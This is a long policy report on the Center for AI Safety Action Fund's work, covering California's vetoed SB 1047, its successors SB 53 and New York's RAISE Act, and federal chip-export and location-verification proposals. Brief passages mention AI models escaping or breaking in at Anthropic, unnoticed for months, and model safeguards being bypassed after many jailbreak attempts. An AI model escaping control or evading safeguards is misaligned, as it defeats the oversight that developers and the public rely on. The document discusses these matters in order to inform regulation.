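Astral Codex Ten credits Economic Security's network with the idea of CalCompute, a public computing cluster for academics and others who could not afford their own. The blog favoured the bill and relied on anonymous sources among its supporters. Encode Justice recruited more than a hundred actors late in the campaign. Besides its drafting work, the Action Fund commissioned a poll and published explanations of the amendments. Hendrycks spoke about the bill with Elon Musk a few days before Musk endorsed it.

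### Which models and which harms

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the version that reached the governor, defined a "covered model" as one trained using more than 10^26 operations, where that much computing would cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had used the same threshold for operations. According to 80,000 Hours, no model met both criteria in August 2024.

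From 2027, a state agency was to update the computing threshold every year, while the $100 million cost threshold could rise only with inflation. The bill covered only models that exceeded both thresholds, so raising the computing threshold could exempt models, but lowering it could not extend the bill to models below the cost threshold.

The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which covered:

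- mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with little human oversight, in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it
- other harms of comparable severity

The first two are mostly cases of malicious use, and the third is close to what CAIS means by a rogue AI. The third compares the conduct to a human crime, so a court would not have had to decide whether a machine can intend anything. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

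### The duties

Most of the duties fell on the developer, meaning whoever trained the model, but those in the last row of the table applied to companies that operate large computing clusters.

| Duty | What it required | Source of risk it addressed |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Before training, protect the model against theft and misuse, including by skilled and well-funded attackers | Organizational risks, malicious use |
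| Full shutdown | Before training, be able to stop the training and every copy the developer controls | Rogue AIs |
| Safety and security protocol | Before training, write down the protections, the tests and the conditions for a shutdown, and publish a redacted copy | Organizational risks |
| Tests and safeguards | Before release, check whether the model could cause critical harm, and add safeguards | Malicious use, rogue AIs |
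| Limit on release | Do not release or use a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | AI race |
| Audit | From 2026, hire an independent auditor every year | Organizational risks |
| Incident reports | Tell the state's attorney general within 72 hours of learning of an escape, a theft or similar | Organizational risks, rogue AIs |
| Whistleblowers | Do not stop or punish employees who report dangers to the state | Organizational risks |
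| Customer checks | Identify customers who rent enough computing to train a covered model, and be able to cut them off | Malicious use, rogue AIs |

The protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company had followed it. Senior staff had to be responsible for it, and the chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign a yearly statement of compliance. In the CAIS paper's story about weak safety culture, a risk officer resigns in silence because of a non-disparagement agreement. Under SB 1047, no contract could have stopped that officer from going to the attorney general. This protection also applied to unpaid advisers, and to warnings about models too small to be covered by the rest of the bill.

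The shutdown duty was narrower than the off-switch that CAIS had proposed in 2023. It covered only copies under the developer's control, and the developer had to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. Companies had to report an incident within 72 hours of learning about it, so the state would not hear about an incident that nobody noticed. Anthropic overlooked one of the break-ins by its models from January to August 2026, and the reporting duty would not have revealed it any sooner.

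Calvin argued that binding rules were needed because companies left to themselves would choose speed over safety. A common standard addresses this commercial part of the AI race but does nothing about military competition. SB 1047's duties also did not apply where they strictly conflicted with a federal contract.

### A model worth $150 million

Suppose that Firm A trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations for $150 million. The model meets both of the bill's tests for coverage, so Firm A has every duty except the customer checks. If Firm A rents the machines, their owner must record Firm A's identity, how it pays and what it wants to train. This requirement applied only to clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations a second. At that speed, the training would take two million seconds, or about 23 days.

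Firm B then fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on extra data. Firm B becomes a developer itself if it uses at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spends more than $10 million. At Firm A's price, that many operations would cost $22.5 million.

- **Firm B spends $25 million.** Its version is a new covered model, and Firm B owes the same duties as Firm A.
- **Firm B spends $15 million.** It has passed the cost test but used only 2 × 10^25 operations. Its version is a "derivative" of Firm A's model, and Firm A must take reasonable care that it does not cause critical harm.
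- **Firm B spends $100,000.** Firm B owes nothing. The sponsors understood Firm A to remain responsible, but the wording did not quite achieve that.

The third case is difficult because the bill defined a fine-tuned derivative as a copy whose fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this excludes a copy that Firm B altered for $100,000. This was probably a drafting slip, and Firm A would still have had some responsibility, because it had to test whether outsiders could modify its model dangerously, and critical harm included harm that the original model "materially enabled". But the sponsors worried most about someone removing a model's safeguards for a small sum, and in that case a court would have had to infer what they meant.

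Suppose Firm A breaks the law and a disaster follows. The maximum civil penalty for a first violation was 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, which is $15 million for Firm A. For later violations it was 30%, or $45 million. A cyberattack had to cause at least $500 million in damage to count as critical harm on that basis alone. The maximum penalty for a first violation would be 3% of that amount, and because it depended on the cost of training, it would be no larger if the disaster cost $50 billion.

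Calvin estimated that compliance would cost a single-digit percentage of the cost of training. At 5%, Firm A would pay $7.5 million. Considering only the first penalty, complying would save the firm money only if violating the bill carried more than a 50% chance of the full $15 million penalty. The attorney general could also seek court orders, compensation and punitive damages, none of which the bill capped. Those remedies would have had to provide most of the deterrence, though a company cannot pay more than it owns. Cluster operators faced much smaller penalties of $50,000 for a first violation and at most $10 million for a related series.

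### What the amendments gave up

The Senate passed an early version in the spring by 32 votes to 1. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists five amended versions between 5 June and 22 August. Startups' complaints had led Wiener to add the $100 million test. By June the shutdown duty no longer applied to copies outside the developer's control, which reassured people who build on open weights.

Wiener made the largest changes in August. Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, lists them with a reason for each, and the main concessions were these:

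| Earlier text | Final text | Who had wanted the change |
|---|---|---|
| A new state agency, the Frontier Model Division | An existing agency, with a nine-member board | Anthropic, and legislators facing a budget deficit |
| Civil penalties before any harm | Penalties only after harm or an imminent threat to public safety | Anthropic and other developers |
| "Reasonable assurance" of safety | "Reasonable care" | Developers |
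| Certification under penalty of perjury | A statement of compliance | Critics who said founders could go to prison |
| No permanent dollar floor for fine-tuning | No duties below $10 million | Open-source developers |
| Uniform prices for customers | No rule on prices | Startups and larger companies |
| Specific tests described before training | Specific tests recorded before release | Developers, who said tests change as a model develops |

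The changes in the second and last rows moved the bill furthest from the principle of affirmative safety that CAIS had defended in 2023. Companies no longer had to describe particular tests before training a model, and the state could not fine them for carelessness that had not yet endangered anyone. In return, companies had to publish redacted protocols and audit reports, and auditors who lied faced penalties.

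Consumer Watchdog's *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor* complained that legislators had amended the bill at Anthropic's suggestion. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", without quite endorsing it. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it. Calvin thought the opposition had become more vocal as the bill was weakened because opponents cared less about the details than about stopping the first law of its kind.

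### The votes and the veto

The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* page on Kris Yotam's wiki gives the final count as 48 to 16, although Senator Scott Wiener's office had announced 49 to 15. The Senate approved the amended text the next day by 30 to 9.

The decision then passed to Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat. Eight California Democrats in Congress had already written to ask him to veto the bill, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, had come out against it. The American Prospect calculated that the three Silicon Valley members who headed the letter had received $4.2 million over their careers from AI companies, AI investors and software firms whose trade groups opposed the bill, including gifts from employees. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz hired a lobbyist close to Newsom.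 Unions, more than 120 employees of frontier AI companies and over 4,000 people who telephoned the governor's office supported the bill. *Astral Codex Ten*, which also supported it, blames the veto on a few billionaire investors to whom Newsom owed favours. That may be right, but it is only a suspicion.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his message to the state senate, Newsom (2024) objected that it regulated models by their size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also criticized the bill for imposing strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large model, regardless of whether the model was used in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions. He wrote that any rules should be based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading.

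Newsom accepted much of the sponsors' case. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the view that California had no role in regulating AI's national security implications.

*Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, includes Wiener's reply that the governor had faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. The two complaints are consistent if Newsom meant that the law should regulate uses of AI instead of models. *Astral Codex Ten* considers that reading and objects that a terrorist who adapts a published model will not obey rules on its use, so the law can reach only the developer. This objection is strong for biological weapons but weaker for a badly run hospital system or power grid,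 where the user is a company that a regulator can inspect.

Wiener also said he would have welcomed the governor's criticisms while there was still time to change the text. An override needs two thirds of each house, or 54 votes in the Assembly, where the bill had won 48.

### Is computing power a good measure of danger?

Calvin conceded that some dangerous models would fall below the threshold. He defended it by comparing it to a speed limit, which is also somewhat arbitrary, but drivers know what it is. He said a rule covering any model its developer judged dangerous would have left every startup unsure whether it applied to them. He added that if someone could build a very dangerous model for $10,000, no state liability law would keep it from spreading.

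Events soon favoured Newsom's side of this argument. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a large, general-purpose model that competed with the leading American ones. DeepSeek put the cost of its final training run at about $5.6 million, less than a tenth of the bill's $100 million threshold. If cheap models trail the frontier by only a few months, a law on expensive models provides only a few months of protection. That time can be valuable if defenders use it, but the bill contained nothing to help them do so.

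### Would it have hurt open weights?

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, published a coalition letter warning that the bill would limit access to future open models. Researchers depend on such access to study how models work and how to make them safe. The bill would also have required developers to take reasonable care against what others might do with released weights that cannot be recalled.

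Calvin replied that the bill treated open and closed models alike, except for the shutdown rule, which favoured open ones. It also did not affect existing models. He put the cost of Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest open model at the time, at well under $100 million. The bill did not impose strict liability, so a careful developer would not have been liable for every misuse. He argued that a careless developer might already be liable under existing negligence law, and that the disclaimer in an open-source licence does not bind third parties whom the model harms.

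Some of the opposition was based on a mistake about the bill's shutdown requirement, which did not cover copies of a model outside the developer's control. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, wrote in Fortune that this "kill switch" would devastate open-source AI, and members of Congress cited her article. Brookings, a research institute in Washington, warned that misrepresentations of the bill had affected even its final amendment.

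Stated accurately, the objection is that the bill would have led some companies to stop publishing their most powerful models. The sponsors would have considered that a success, at least where testing showed that a model could help attack critical infrastructure and that anyone could cheaply remove its safeguards. The two sides therefore disagreed less about the bill's effect than about whether those models should be publicly available.

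### State or federal rules?

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) told Newsom that the bill was premature and would duplicate federal work. Pelosi also thought the federal government should handle the matter. Calvin answered that California had acted on data privacy and green energy while Congress was stalled, and that Congress might take a very long time to act.

Semafor's *AI safety bill driven by fears Trump would reverse efforts* (2024) reported in June that the bill's backers also wanted protection in case Donald Trump returned to office and undid federal AI policy. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back, in January 2025. The duplication the Chamber had complained of had largely disappeared within four months of the veto.

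Companies that do business in many states have a fair complaint about conflicting rules, and SB 1047 allowed for this by giving way to any federal law that overrode it. The threat to leave California was less serious, because the bill applied to anyone who did business there. A company that moved its offices would also have had to give up its California customers to escape the bill.

### How the pollsters asked

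Each side had polls that showed the public agreed with it. The Action Fund commissioned David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024). The California Chamber of Commerce, an opponent, promoted the results of Rosenblatt's *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024). The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), which campaigns for AI regulation, ran several polls, beginning with its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024). A national affiliate of Economic Security California Action paid for YouGov's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024), a nationwide poll. The last poll, AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, used questions that the institute wrote with Dean Ball, a researcher sceptical of the bill.

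| Poll, 2024 | Support | Oppose | What the question told people |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, May | 77% | Not reported | Companies must test for catastrophic dangers and add safeguards |
| AIPI, July | 59% | 20% | Arguments from both sides |
| Rosenblatt, August | 28% | 46% | A new agency could fine small startups, and companies might leave |
| YouGov, September | 78% | 12% | Almost the same as in May |
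| AIPI with Ball, September | 62% | 25% | Arguments from both sides, agreed jointly |

Support ranged over 50 points, far more than sampling error could explain. Binder and YouGov asked nearly identical questions and got nearly identical answers, although Binder polled Californians and YouGov polled the nation. Binder and Rosenblatt polled similar groups of Californians, but their results were 49 points apart. Most people were probably hearing about the bill for the first time and judged whatever description the pollster gave them.

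Rosenblatt's question was the least accurate. It said that small startups might pay "tens of millions of dollars in fines", but a first fine could reach $10 million only if the model had cost at least $100 million to train. Respondents had also just read that AI could bring California up to 11 million jobs. The sponsors' question was more subtly biased, because it described the dangers and the remedy without mentioning any drawbacks.

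YouGov then asked whether Newsom should sign or reject the bill, without offering "not sure" as an answer, and 80% chose signing while 20% chose rejection. If those who had already taken a side kept to it, about four in five of the undecided chose rejection.

The jointly written poll deserves the most weight, and it also shows that support was soft. Respondents favored the bill 62% to 25% after a short account of both cases, but only 48% to 33% when the pollsters named prominent people and groups on each side. Two weeks later, the sponsors' press release on the veto still listed "77% of California voters" among the bill's supporters.

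The share of respondents who strongly supported the proposal also varied with the wording, from 55% in the David Binder Research poll to 11% in the Rosenblatt poll. People who express strong support moments after hearing a description may not feel the same way by the next election. If few voters remember the bill by then, a governor who vetoed it loses little, whereas investors who fought it for months will remember.

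### Gray Swan and Hendrycks's other roles

On 19 July 2024, Pirate Wires (2024) reported that Hendrycks had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sold tools for checking the safety of AI models and had launched publicly that week. SB 1047 would have made developers test their models and pay for yearly audits, so critics said Hendrycks had helped write a law that would create customers for his own business.

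Gray Swan (2024) responded six days later. The company took no position on the bill, said that it was not and would not become an auditor, and announced that Hendrycks would give up his entire stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict". He stayed on as an unpaid adviser. *Astral Codex Ten* values the stake at about $20 million.

Hendrycks had a conflict of interest even if Gray Swan never audited anyone, since a legal duty to test models raises demand for every testing tool. He removed the financial interest by giving up his shares, which is strong evidence that money was not his motive. But he did so only after a hostile article, when the bill had already passed the Senate. An organization that drafts legislation would do better to disclose and resolve such interests before it starts drafting.

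Hendrycks has also advised two AI companies for token pay. He became safety adviser to Musk's company xAI in 2023, and Time reported that he took a salary of $1 a year and no equity to avoid conflicts of interest. SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025), a conference profile, still listed him in the role in April 2025. Goldman (2024), in *Elon Musk’s xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*, reported that in November 2024 he took a similar position at Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, for $12 a year and no equity.

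He holds no shares in these companies, so he doesn't profit when they do well, but the roles still give him access and allies. Musk endorsed SB 1047, and Scale AI's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with him a few months after the appointment. A critic could ask whether he would criticize xAI as readily as its competitors, though that worry has little force for SB 1047, which would have bound xAI too if it trained a large enough model.

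### What survived in SB 53 and the RAISE Act

When he vetoed the bill, Newsom announced a group of experts, including Fei-Fei Li, to advise on AI rules. Wiener introduced SB 53 in 2025, and Newsom signed it on 29 September, a year after the veto. New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after its sponsors agreed to changes that brought it closer to the California law.

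| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York, as agreed with Hochul) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main targets | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Developers of models above 10^26 operations with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Large frontier developers, defined much as in SB 53 |
| Safety document | Required, with a duty of reasonable care | Company must publish its framework and follow it | Much the same as SB 53 |
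| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Shutdown capability | Yes | No | No |
| Largest penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Takes effect | Never | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

The two laws kept SB 1047's disclosure requirements and dropped most of the rest. Under SB 53, a company may set its own safety standard, and the state can punish it for failing to publish that standard, breaking it or misleading the public about it. The law does not forbid releasing an unreasonably dangerous model. Firm A, with its $150 million model, would face at most $1 million per violation instead of $15 million.

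A California State Assembly analysis from September 2025 shows that in the last weeks, legislators cut the top penalty from $10 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause harm. The change to incident reporting matters most for prevention, since near misses are often the only warning before a disaster. Legislators also let companies send the state's emergency office confidential summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. Anthropic supported the bill this time.

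The same analysis lists three sponsors, Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action and the new Secure AI Project. The Action Fund is not among them, although Calvin had promised after the veto that it would keep "advocating fiercely for AI safety in California". Declaring sponsorship is voluntary, so its absence does not prove that it did nothing. But two of its people had moved to sponsors, Calvin by joining Encode and Thomas Woodside, who co-wrote the 2023 paper on the four sources, by co-founding the Secure AI Project. The Action Fund's clearest contribution to both laws is therefore indirect, through former colleagues and through the ideas in SB 1047, which it had helped to write. New York's legislators, for example, had borrowed that bill's terms "critical harm" and "safety and security protocol" for their first version.

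As of late 2026, California's law is in its first year, and New York's is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Both could face federal lawsuits, because President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court.

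## Asking Washington for chip controls and misuse safeguards

A state can order a developer to test its models, as SB 1047 would have done, but only the federal government can decide which computer chips may leave the country. In Washington, the CAIS Action Fund has put most of its public effort into chips. Its news page carried six items in November 2026, the latest from 2 March, and three of them support one bill, the Chip Security Act.

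### Four priorities and three pillars

The CAIS Action Fund groups its federal requests under four priorities.

| Priority | What the fund asks for |
|---|---|
| Chip manufacturing | Federal money for American plants, immigration rules that keep skilled workers, faster permits |
| Compute security | Stronger enforcement of export controls, chips that stop working in unauthorized countries, a registry of the most advanced chips |
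| Malicious use | Safeguards on models, know-your-customer reporting, protection for whistleblowers |
| Global cooperation | American leadership of a network of national AI safety institutes, joint chip controls with other countries, a part in setting international standards |

The fund bases its request for American chip plants on the possibility that China invades Taiwan. In that case, American companies would lose most of their chip supply while China's own plants kept running. The fund says China spends about as much on chip plants every year as the CHIPS Act provides.

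The list is undated, but it mentions the AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body that the government renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The fund probably wrote the list before then. In July 2026, the fund's home page showed the same four headings.

In early 2025 the Trump administration asked the public what its AI Action Plan should contain. CAIS Action Fund's *CAIS AF Submits Recommendations in Response to Administration’s AI Action Plan RFI*, dated 18 March, rearranges the requests under three pillars from *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that Hendrycks had published with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang 13 days earlier:

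- **Nonproliferation** covers export controls, licences and location checks for chips.
- **Deterrence** covers spying on rivals' AI projects and being able to sabotage them, along with stricter reporting by American developers.
- **Competitiveness** covers chip plants, visas for AI researchers, and secure supplies of drones and robots.

With the new arrangement, the fund's summary of its response adds drones and leaves out customer checks and whistleblowers. The fund also suggested that the AI Safety Institute might turn to enforcing export controls, whereas its list of priorities calls for the institute to lead an international network. People who can test a language model for dangerous abilities may not know how to trace chips through a shell company. If they switched to enforcement, someone else would have to do the testing, and the strategy paper calls for the government to test models'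 safeguards.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that competitiveness is about more than national pride. They expect AI agents to do work that employees do now, so a country's economic strength would depend on how many chips it has to run them. They also argue that superpowers should stop trying to be the only one with capable AI and compete over chip production and drones instead. That contest would be safer if it stayed separate from the race to build powerful AI, but the race depends on chips, so a country that wins the contest over chips is also better placed to build powerful AI.

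The fund has also supported accelerating science in general. CAIS Action Fund's *Joining the ASAP Coalition* (April 2025) announces that the fund joined a group led by Senators Mike Rounds, a Republican, and Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, who want American science to move ten times faster by 2030.

One of the fund's requests soon became government policy when the AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, directed officials to explore location verification for AI chips. The fund can claim only part of the credit, because senators and representatives had introduced the Chip Security Act two months earlier.

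### Following a chip from sale to scrap

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". Chips resemble uranium in that few companies can make them and officials can count them, which isn't possible with algorithms. Hendrycks and colleagues also cite a correlation of over 95% between the computing power used to train a model and its scores on standard tests. But that figure comes from comparing models of vastly different sizes, so it does not show that a country with half the chips must have much worse AI. DeepSeek's V3 model, which was cheap to train, is a reason to doubt that claim.

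The proposed controls would follow each chip through its working life. Suppose a data centre in Singapore orders 1,000 advanced chips.

The seller applies for a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls. The application names the chips, the buyer and any transfers the buyer plans. A buyer with a good record might not need a licence for each purchase, but it would have to notify the authorities every time it sold or moved a chip. A registry of the kind the Action Fund wants would then show who should be holding each of the 1,000 chips.

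Officers would visit to check that the chips are there, but they wouldn't need to count them all. If the operator has secretly sent 100 of its 1,000 chips to China, an officer who asks to see 30 chips, picked at random by serial number, has about a 96% chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.9³⁰). Tamper-evident cameras could watch the racks between visits, and satellites could spot large undeclared data centres. When the chips wear out, officials would confirm their destruction, so that nobody could report a working chip as scrap and sell it.

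Enforcing chip controls takes staff, and CAIS Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* (September 2025) says BIS lacks the resources to stop smuggling. The fund's priorities include a public-private foundation to support the bureau. Private money could pay for more officers, but chipmakers are among the most likely donors, and they earn money on every chip sold. The foundation would need rules to keep them from influencing inspections.

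### What a ping can prove

Location verification would let officials check a chip's location between visits. In the version the Action Fund prefers, a trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip returns a digital signature that only it can produce, and the server measures how long the exchange took.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If the server receives the chip's answer 5 milliseconds after sending its request, the signal spent at most 2.5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is within about 500 km. Each extra millisecond of round trip adds 100 km to the possible distance. The chip is usually much closer than the limit, because cables rarely run straight and the chip needs time to compute its signature. A radio link can carry a signal at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so a verifier who suspected a radio link would have to allow for 750 km.

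Whether locating a chip to within 500 km is enough depends on geography. Fuzhou, on the Chinese coast, is about 250 km from Taipei, so a 5-millisecond reply to a server in Taipei doesn't show which side of the strait the chip is on. A reply in under 2.5 milliseconds would rule out Fuzhou. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* (December 2025) promises an accuracy of about 50 miles, or 80 km. For that, the whole exchange, including the chip's computing time, must take no more than 0.8 milliseconds, which requires a server close to every large data centre that buys American chips. Readings from several servers can narrow the area further.

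A fast reply proves that the chip is near the server, because no signal can travel faster than physics allows, but a slow reply proves very little because anyone can delay a signal. If a chip sold to Singapore takes 40 milliseconds to answer a server there, it could be in Shanghai, 3,800 km away, or in Singapore on a congested network, so the seller would have to investigate.

The server locates whatever holds the chip's secret key, so a smuggler who extracted the key could leave a small computer in Singapore to answer for a chip in Shenzhen. The test also can't show who is using the chip, since a Chinese company can rent computing power in Singapore over the internet. And if a smuggled chip stopped answering, the seller would be alerted but wouldn't know where it had gone.

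The fund stresses that the chip's owner would control the software, so nobody could use it to spy on the owner's work. This should reassure honest customers, but smugglers would also control the software on their chips and have no reason to leave it running. Verification is most useful for detecting when a chip disappears from a legitimate data centre and for directing scarce inspectors to places where this happens repeatedly.

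### The Chip Security Act and the missing kill switch

Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, lead the Chip Security Act in the House, and Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, leads it in the Senate, according to FDD Action (2026), a national security advocacy group. Huizenga and Foster introduced the bill on 15 May 2025. The CAIS Action Fund has defended it since that autumn and formally endorsed it in March 2026 in *Center for AI Safety Action Fund Endorses the Chip Security Act*.

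Pings would be optional under the bill. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists four ways to comply: periodic audits at the buyer's site, certification by an American company that keeps control of the chips, pings, or another method that the Commerce Department approves. This choice helps data centres that have no internet connection for security reasons, but the weakest option may become the usual one. Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), a critique by a blogger with no legal training, points out that an operator who knows when inspectors are coming can put the right chips in place beforehand. The 96% in the Singapore example would then be worthless. Nuclear inspectors deal with this problem by arriving at short notice.

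The deadlines also troubled Rehman. The text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require the security measures, and the department would have to do so only "to the maximum extent practicable".

The CAIS Action Fund's defence of the bill conflicts with one of its own priorities. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, objected that the bill would put kill switches into its products. The fund answered that it did not want kill switches either, and pointed out that the bill rules out any requirement for "a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Yet the fund still asks, on its priorities page, for geofencing that makes chips unusable in unauthorized countries, which is a kill switch triggered by location. Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend chips that disable themselves when they cross a forbidden border. The fund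 may have settled for a bill that could pass, but a foreign buyer who reads both statements has reason to suspect that verification is a first step toward geofencing.

Much of the opposition to the Chip Security Act is about trust. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* warns that a government tracking mandate would make foreign customers doubt the privacy of American technology. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* compares the bill to the Clipper chip, an encryption device with a government back door. A researcher found a serious flaw in the chip in 1994, and hardly anyone used it. The fund replies that the Clipper chip existed to let officials read private messages, whereas a ping shows only a rough location. That answers the comparison fairly well, though any new software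 on a chip gives hackers something more to attack.

The industry's objection on feasibility has weakened. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately said chip tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. The fund cites working prototypes on the H100, an older Nvidia chip.

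### Smuggling, lost sales and Chinese chips

By one estimate, smugglers took 140,000 advanced chips worth $5 billion to $7 billion to China in 2024. According to FDD Action, Reuters reported in February 2026 that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips, Nvidia's most advanced at the time. Chips made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC also turned up inside a Huawei processor, which would have broken American rules. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, describes large-scale smuggling that undermines the controls.

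Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence" of diversion, according to the CAIS Action Fund. He testified at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that he now believed computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled, PBS News reported. A few weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had issued a rule to close a loophole in its chip controls. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to a scandal that had briefly cost Huang his job.

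Smuggling on this scale shows that many chips get past the controls. It also shows that Chinese companies still want American chips badly enough to break the law for them, so both people who want stricter controls and people who think controls are futile can cite it. Choosing between these views requires knowing how many chips China would have bought without controls. The fund quotes an estimate that Chinese companies wanted 1.8 million of Nvidia's H20 chips a year. At that level of demand, 140,000 smuggled chips would be about 8%, though the comparison is rough because the H20 was a weaker model made for the Chinese market.

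Lost sales reduce Nvidia's profits and the research those profits pay for. The fund answers that every chip sold to a rival is one fewer for American firms. This is true while manufacturers can't keep up with orders, but if demand for AI chips fell, refusing Chinese customers would leave chips unsold.

The objection about Chinese self-reliance is harder to answer, and the CAIS Action Fund partly accepts it, writing that each broad restriction "accelerates China's efforts to build indigenous capacity". It proposes location checks as a solution, arguing that officials who can track chips can safely allow more exports to friendly countries, which would then have less reason to buy from Huawei. That is a good argument about Malaysia or the Gulf states, but it doesn't address China's own incentive to build chips, since better checks would make American chips harder for Chinese companies to get.

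China's progress since 2025 has been uneven. The fund wrote in September 2025 that Huawei could make only 200,000 AI chips annually and that DeepSeek had tried and failed to train a model on them. In December 2026 DeepSeek said that Huawei's newer Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for one of its models, TechNode reported. This does not contradict the earlier failure, because answering users' questions demands less of a chip than training does, but it frees smuggled and imported chips for training. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that one of China's largest AI sites had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. Controls have evidently not stopped Chinese chipmaking, and China remains far behind in total computing power. It is uncertain how much of that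 gap is due to the controls, because China was spending heavily on its own chip plants anyway.

The fund's lobbying has also moved away from the strategy paper behind it. In the paper, nonproliferation is mainly meant to keep AI from "rogue actors", which Hendrycks and colleagues define as terrorist groups and small pariah states. They hope to persuade China to guard its own chips, as the United States helped Russia secure its uranium after the Soviet collapse. The fund's case for the Chip Security Act, however, is almost entirely about keeping chips from China. Terrorists would need far fewer chips than a country, because running an existing model takes much less computing than training one. Counting chips does little to stop them if they can download the model's weights for free.

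### Safeguards, customer checks and whistleblowers

The priorities page only names the misuse measures. Hendrycks and colleagues give more detail about how the first two would work together.

A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and add "circuit breakers" that interrupt the model when its internal activity resembles work on weapons. Some systems with these protections withstood tens of thousands of attempts before anyone bypassed them. Typing that many attempts by hand is hard, but a program can make them easily.

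Customer checks make those attempts harder to repeat. A company that knows who its users are can ban someone after the first hundred suspicious requests, and that person must pass another identity check before making a hundred more. Safeguards and identity checks therefore work better together. The checks also allow more access, since a company could lift the restrictions for a virologist whose laboratory it has verified and keep them for a new anonymous account.

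The Action Fund's version adds a duty to report, which raises questions that the strategy paper leaves open. Banks report suspicious payments, which are easy to describe. But a suspicious conversation with an AI system might be a novelist's research or a student's homework, and the report would contain what the person wrote. The paper counts validating customers' information among the "wicked" problems, which have no final solution.

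To push companies to maintain these safeguards, Hendrycks and colleagues would have the government test them, since much of what officials know about weapons is classified. They would also presume a developer partly responsible when somebody uses its model to cause great harm. They do not propose licences, which CAIS supported for frontier models in 2023. They argue in the 2025 paper that good practice changes every year and that most agencies lack the expertise to recognize it. Presuming developers partly responsible fits that concern, but as with liability generally, a company cannot pay for harm that exceeds its means.

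Whistleblower protection addresses problems that neither regulators nor customers can see. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced on 15 May 2025, would let employees take a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or their own employer. Employees who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back and receive twice their lost pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, wants courts to be able to intervene before a case ends, because a remedy that arrives years later does little for someone without a salary. It also wants to protect people who go public after official channels have failed, or when the danger is imminent and serious.

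### Offence, defence and open weights

These measures assume that users reach the model through a company. The strategy paper's case for keeping some model weights closed depends on a claim about whether attackers or defenders gain more from powerful AI.

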